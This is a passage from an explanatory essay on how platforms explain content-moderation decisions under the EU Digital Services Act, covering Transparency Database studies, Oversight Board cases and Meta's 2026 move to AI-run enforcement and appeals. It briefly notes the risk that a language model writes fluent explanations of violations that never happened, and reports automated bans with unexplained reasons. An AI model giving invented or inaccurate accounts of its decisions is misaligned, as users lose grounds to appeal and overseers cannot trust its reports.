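Only one of the two rows marked "No" applies to any one ground, and for the rose post it is the contractual row. The forum's terms contain no rule against toxicity, so the label doesn't refer to any rule in them. Naming rule 2 would supply the ground but not the explanation, which would have to say something like "you called other members idiots".

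A platform that banned "toxic content" would still have to explain why a post was toxic, even though the label would then show which rule was broken, as it does on a forum with only one rule. "Our software scored it at 0.93" doesn't give a reason that the post's author could dispute. Article 14 of the same law also requires platforms to state their restrictions in clear and unambiguous language. A rule that depends on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion might not meet that requirement.

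Article 17 requires the information to be as precise and specific as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A company that removes millions of posts a day could argue that, at that scale, individual explanations are not reasonably possible. But the same paragraph also says that the information must let the user make effective use of the available redress. Unless the rose grower knows that advertising was the problem, they can't argue that an advertisement was allowed. The argument from scale will also become harder to sustain as language models make specific reasons easier to draft.

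In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had violated Article 17 of the Digital Services Act by restricting the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology specialist, without an adequate statement of reasons.

The article's requirements are less clear when an unpaid Reddit moderator removes a post. The duty falls on the service provider, and lawyers could disagree about whether a volunteer's decision counts as the provider's.

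### What platforms record in the Transparency Database

Online platforms above a certain size must also send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry records whether the platform considered the content illegal or against its terms. It also gives the ground and explanation as free text, assigns a category from a fixed list, and indicates whether software detected the content and made the decision.

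The fixed list has some of the same weaknesses as a toxicity label. One category, "illegal or harmful speech", could cover an insult, a slur or a defamatory rumour. Platforms could add keywords to be more exact, but they didn't have to. Another of the original categories, "scope of platform service", meant roughly that the content did not belong on the platform.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from two months and found that "scope of platform service" was among the main reasons platforms gave for moderation, along with illegal or harmful speech and sexual content. A user or researcher learns less from that category than from the label "toxic". But the free-text field may include a more specific rule, so the category alone doesn't prove that the user's notice was vague.

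Two other early studies examined the quality of the entries. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analyzed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and many records were inconsistent, especially those from X. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analyzed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the form gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose.

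*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.58 billion moderation actions by the same eight platforms over eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Shahi and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded grounds or actions because of the election. They could not tell whether the platforms had moderated as usual or the records were too coarse to show a difference. The transparency problems that researchers had noted at the start remained nearly a year later.

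More specific entries would help, but they would not show that the platforms had identified the right rules. A platform writes its own entries, and the database doesn't contain the posts. If a platform automatically cited its most common rule for every flagged post, its entries would all be clear and specific, but many would be false. An entry for the rose post that cited only rule 2 would look complete even though the forum had missed the advertisement.

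To check whether the platform cited the right rule, an auditor would need a sample of the posts and several people to judge them against the platform's rules without seeing which one it had cited. Appeals are a poor substitute because most users don't appeal, and a reviewer who agrees that a post should stay down may have no reason to correct the record if the first moderator chose the wrong rule.

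### The specific clause and Meta's notices

The demand for a named rule predates the EU law. In 2018 a group of academics and civil society organisations published the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for content moderation. Under these principles, a notice should identify the removed content, cite the specific clause of the guidelines it violated, say how the platform detected it, and explain how to appeal. A 2021 revision kept the demand for the clause. The principles are voluntary, so a platform that endorses them and then sends generic notices faces criticism but no penalty.

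Meta has been under more direct pressure from its Oversight Board, an independent body that the company set up to review some of its decisions. In January 2021, in one of its first cases, the Board reviewed Facebook's removal of a post that used a slur for Azerbaijanis. Facebook had told the user that the post broke its rule on hate speech, but not that the slur was the reason. The Board agreed with the removal but recommended that Facebook always tell users why it has acted against them, including which specific rule it is enforcing.

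Another case from that month shows how a named rule can be wrong. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms under its adult nudity policy, which expressly allowed such pictures. The company restored the post after the Board took up the case. A notice citing the nudity policy would have passed a check for whether a rule was named, even though the post didn't break it. The notice would still have given the user a good starting point for an appeal, because the policy contained the exception.

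Meta acted on the Board's recommendation gradually. By the end of 2022, its messages to users worldwide gave more detail about violations of its policies on hate speech, bullying and harassment, and dangerous organisations. It also began telling people whether a person or software had removed their content. These changes gave users more information, but they do not show that Meta identified the violations correctly.

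The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations among the potential benefits of Meta's plan to use more advanced AI, and invented output among the risks. A language model could write a fluent explanation of a violation that didn't happen. The Board has had early, confidential access to the new system and is asking the public how companies should handle transparency and appeals, but it has not yet published its guidance.

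### When the appeal is automated too

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI more responsibility for judging which accounts break its rules and for handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of people, including some who did that work. *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of what happened to several users.

Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business from Portugal on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Meta had named the rule, but Article 17 also requires an explanation of the facts. The reported messages contain no account of what in the business was fraudulent, so Hanson could deny the charge but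 had no specific claim to answer.

For appeals, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, but it is not public whether a member of staff supervised the process. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

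A second user, Athenia Rodney, lost the accounts of a community group, JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, and if they posted such material, Meta may have identified the correct rule but punished Rodney for someone else's posts. A notice naming the rule would not have settled this, because Rodney needed someone at Meta to consider who had been using the accounts. Rodney got the matter resolved only after the newspaper stepped in.

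Journalists selected these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are. Meta disputes that AI has made enforcement worse. It says its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations, and that its older tools were responsible for all five of the bans the Times asked about. Those older tools are still part of Meta's record on giving reasons and handling appeals, but they are weak evidence about its newer systems.

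Meta employees gave the Guardian a less favourable account, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that wrongly moderated users now find it harder to get a decision corrected. Some teams have half the staff they once had. Meta responded with the same 13 percent figure and said that people can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

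The statements don't include the number of mistakes behind that figure. If human reviewers were wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions, the new systems would be wrong in 87. Meta also hasn't said whether it counts a removal as a mistake when it was justified but made under the wrong rule. If it doesn't, its systems could get better at deciding what to remove while the reasons in its notices stayed just as unreliable.
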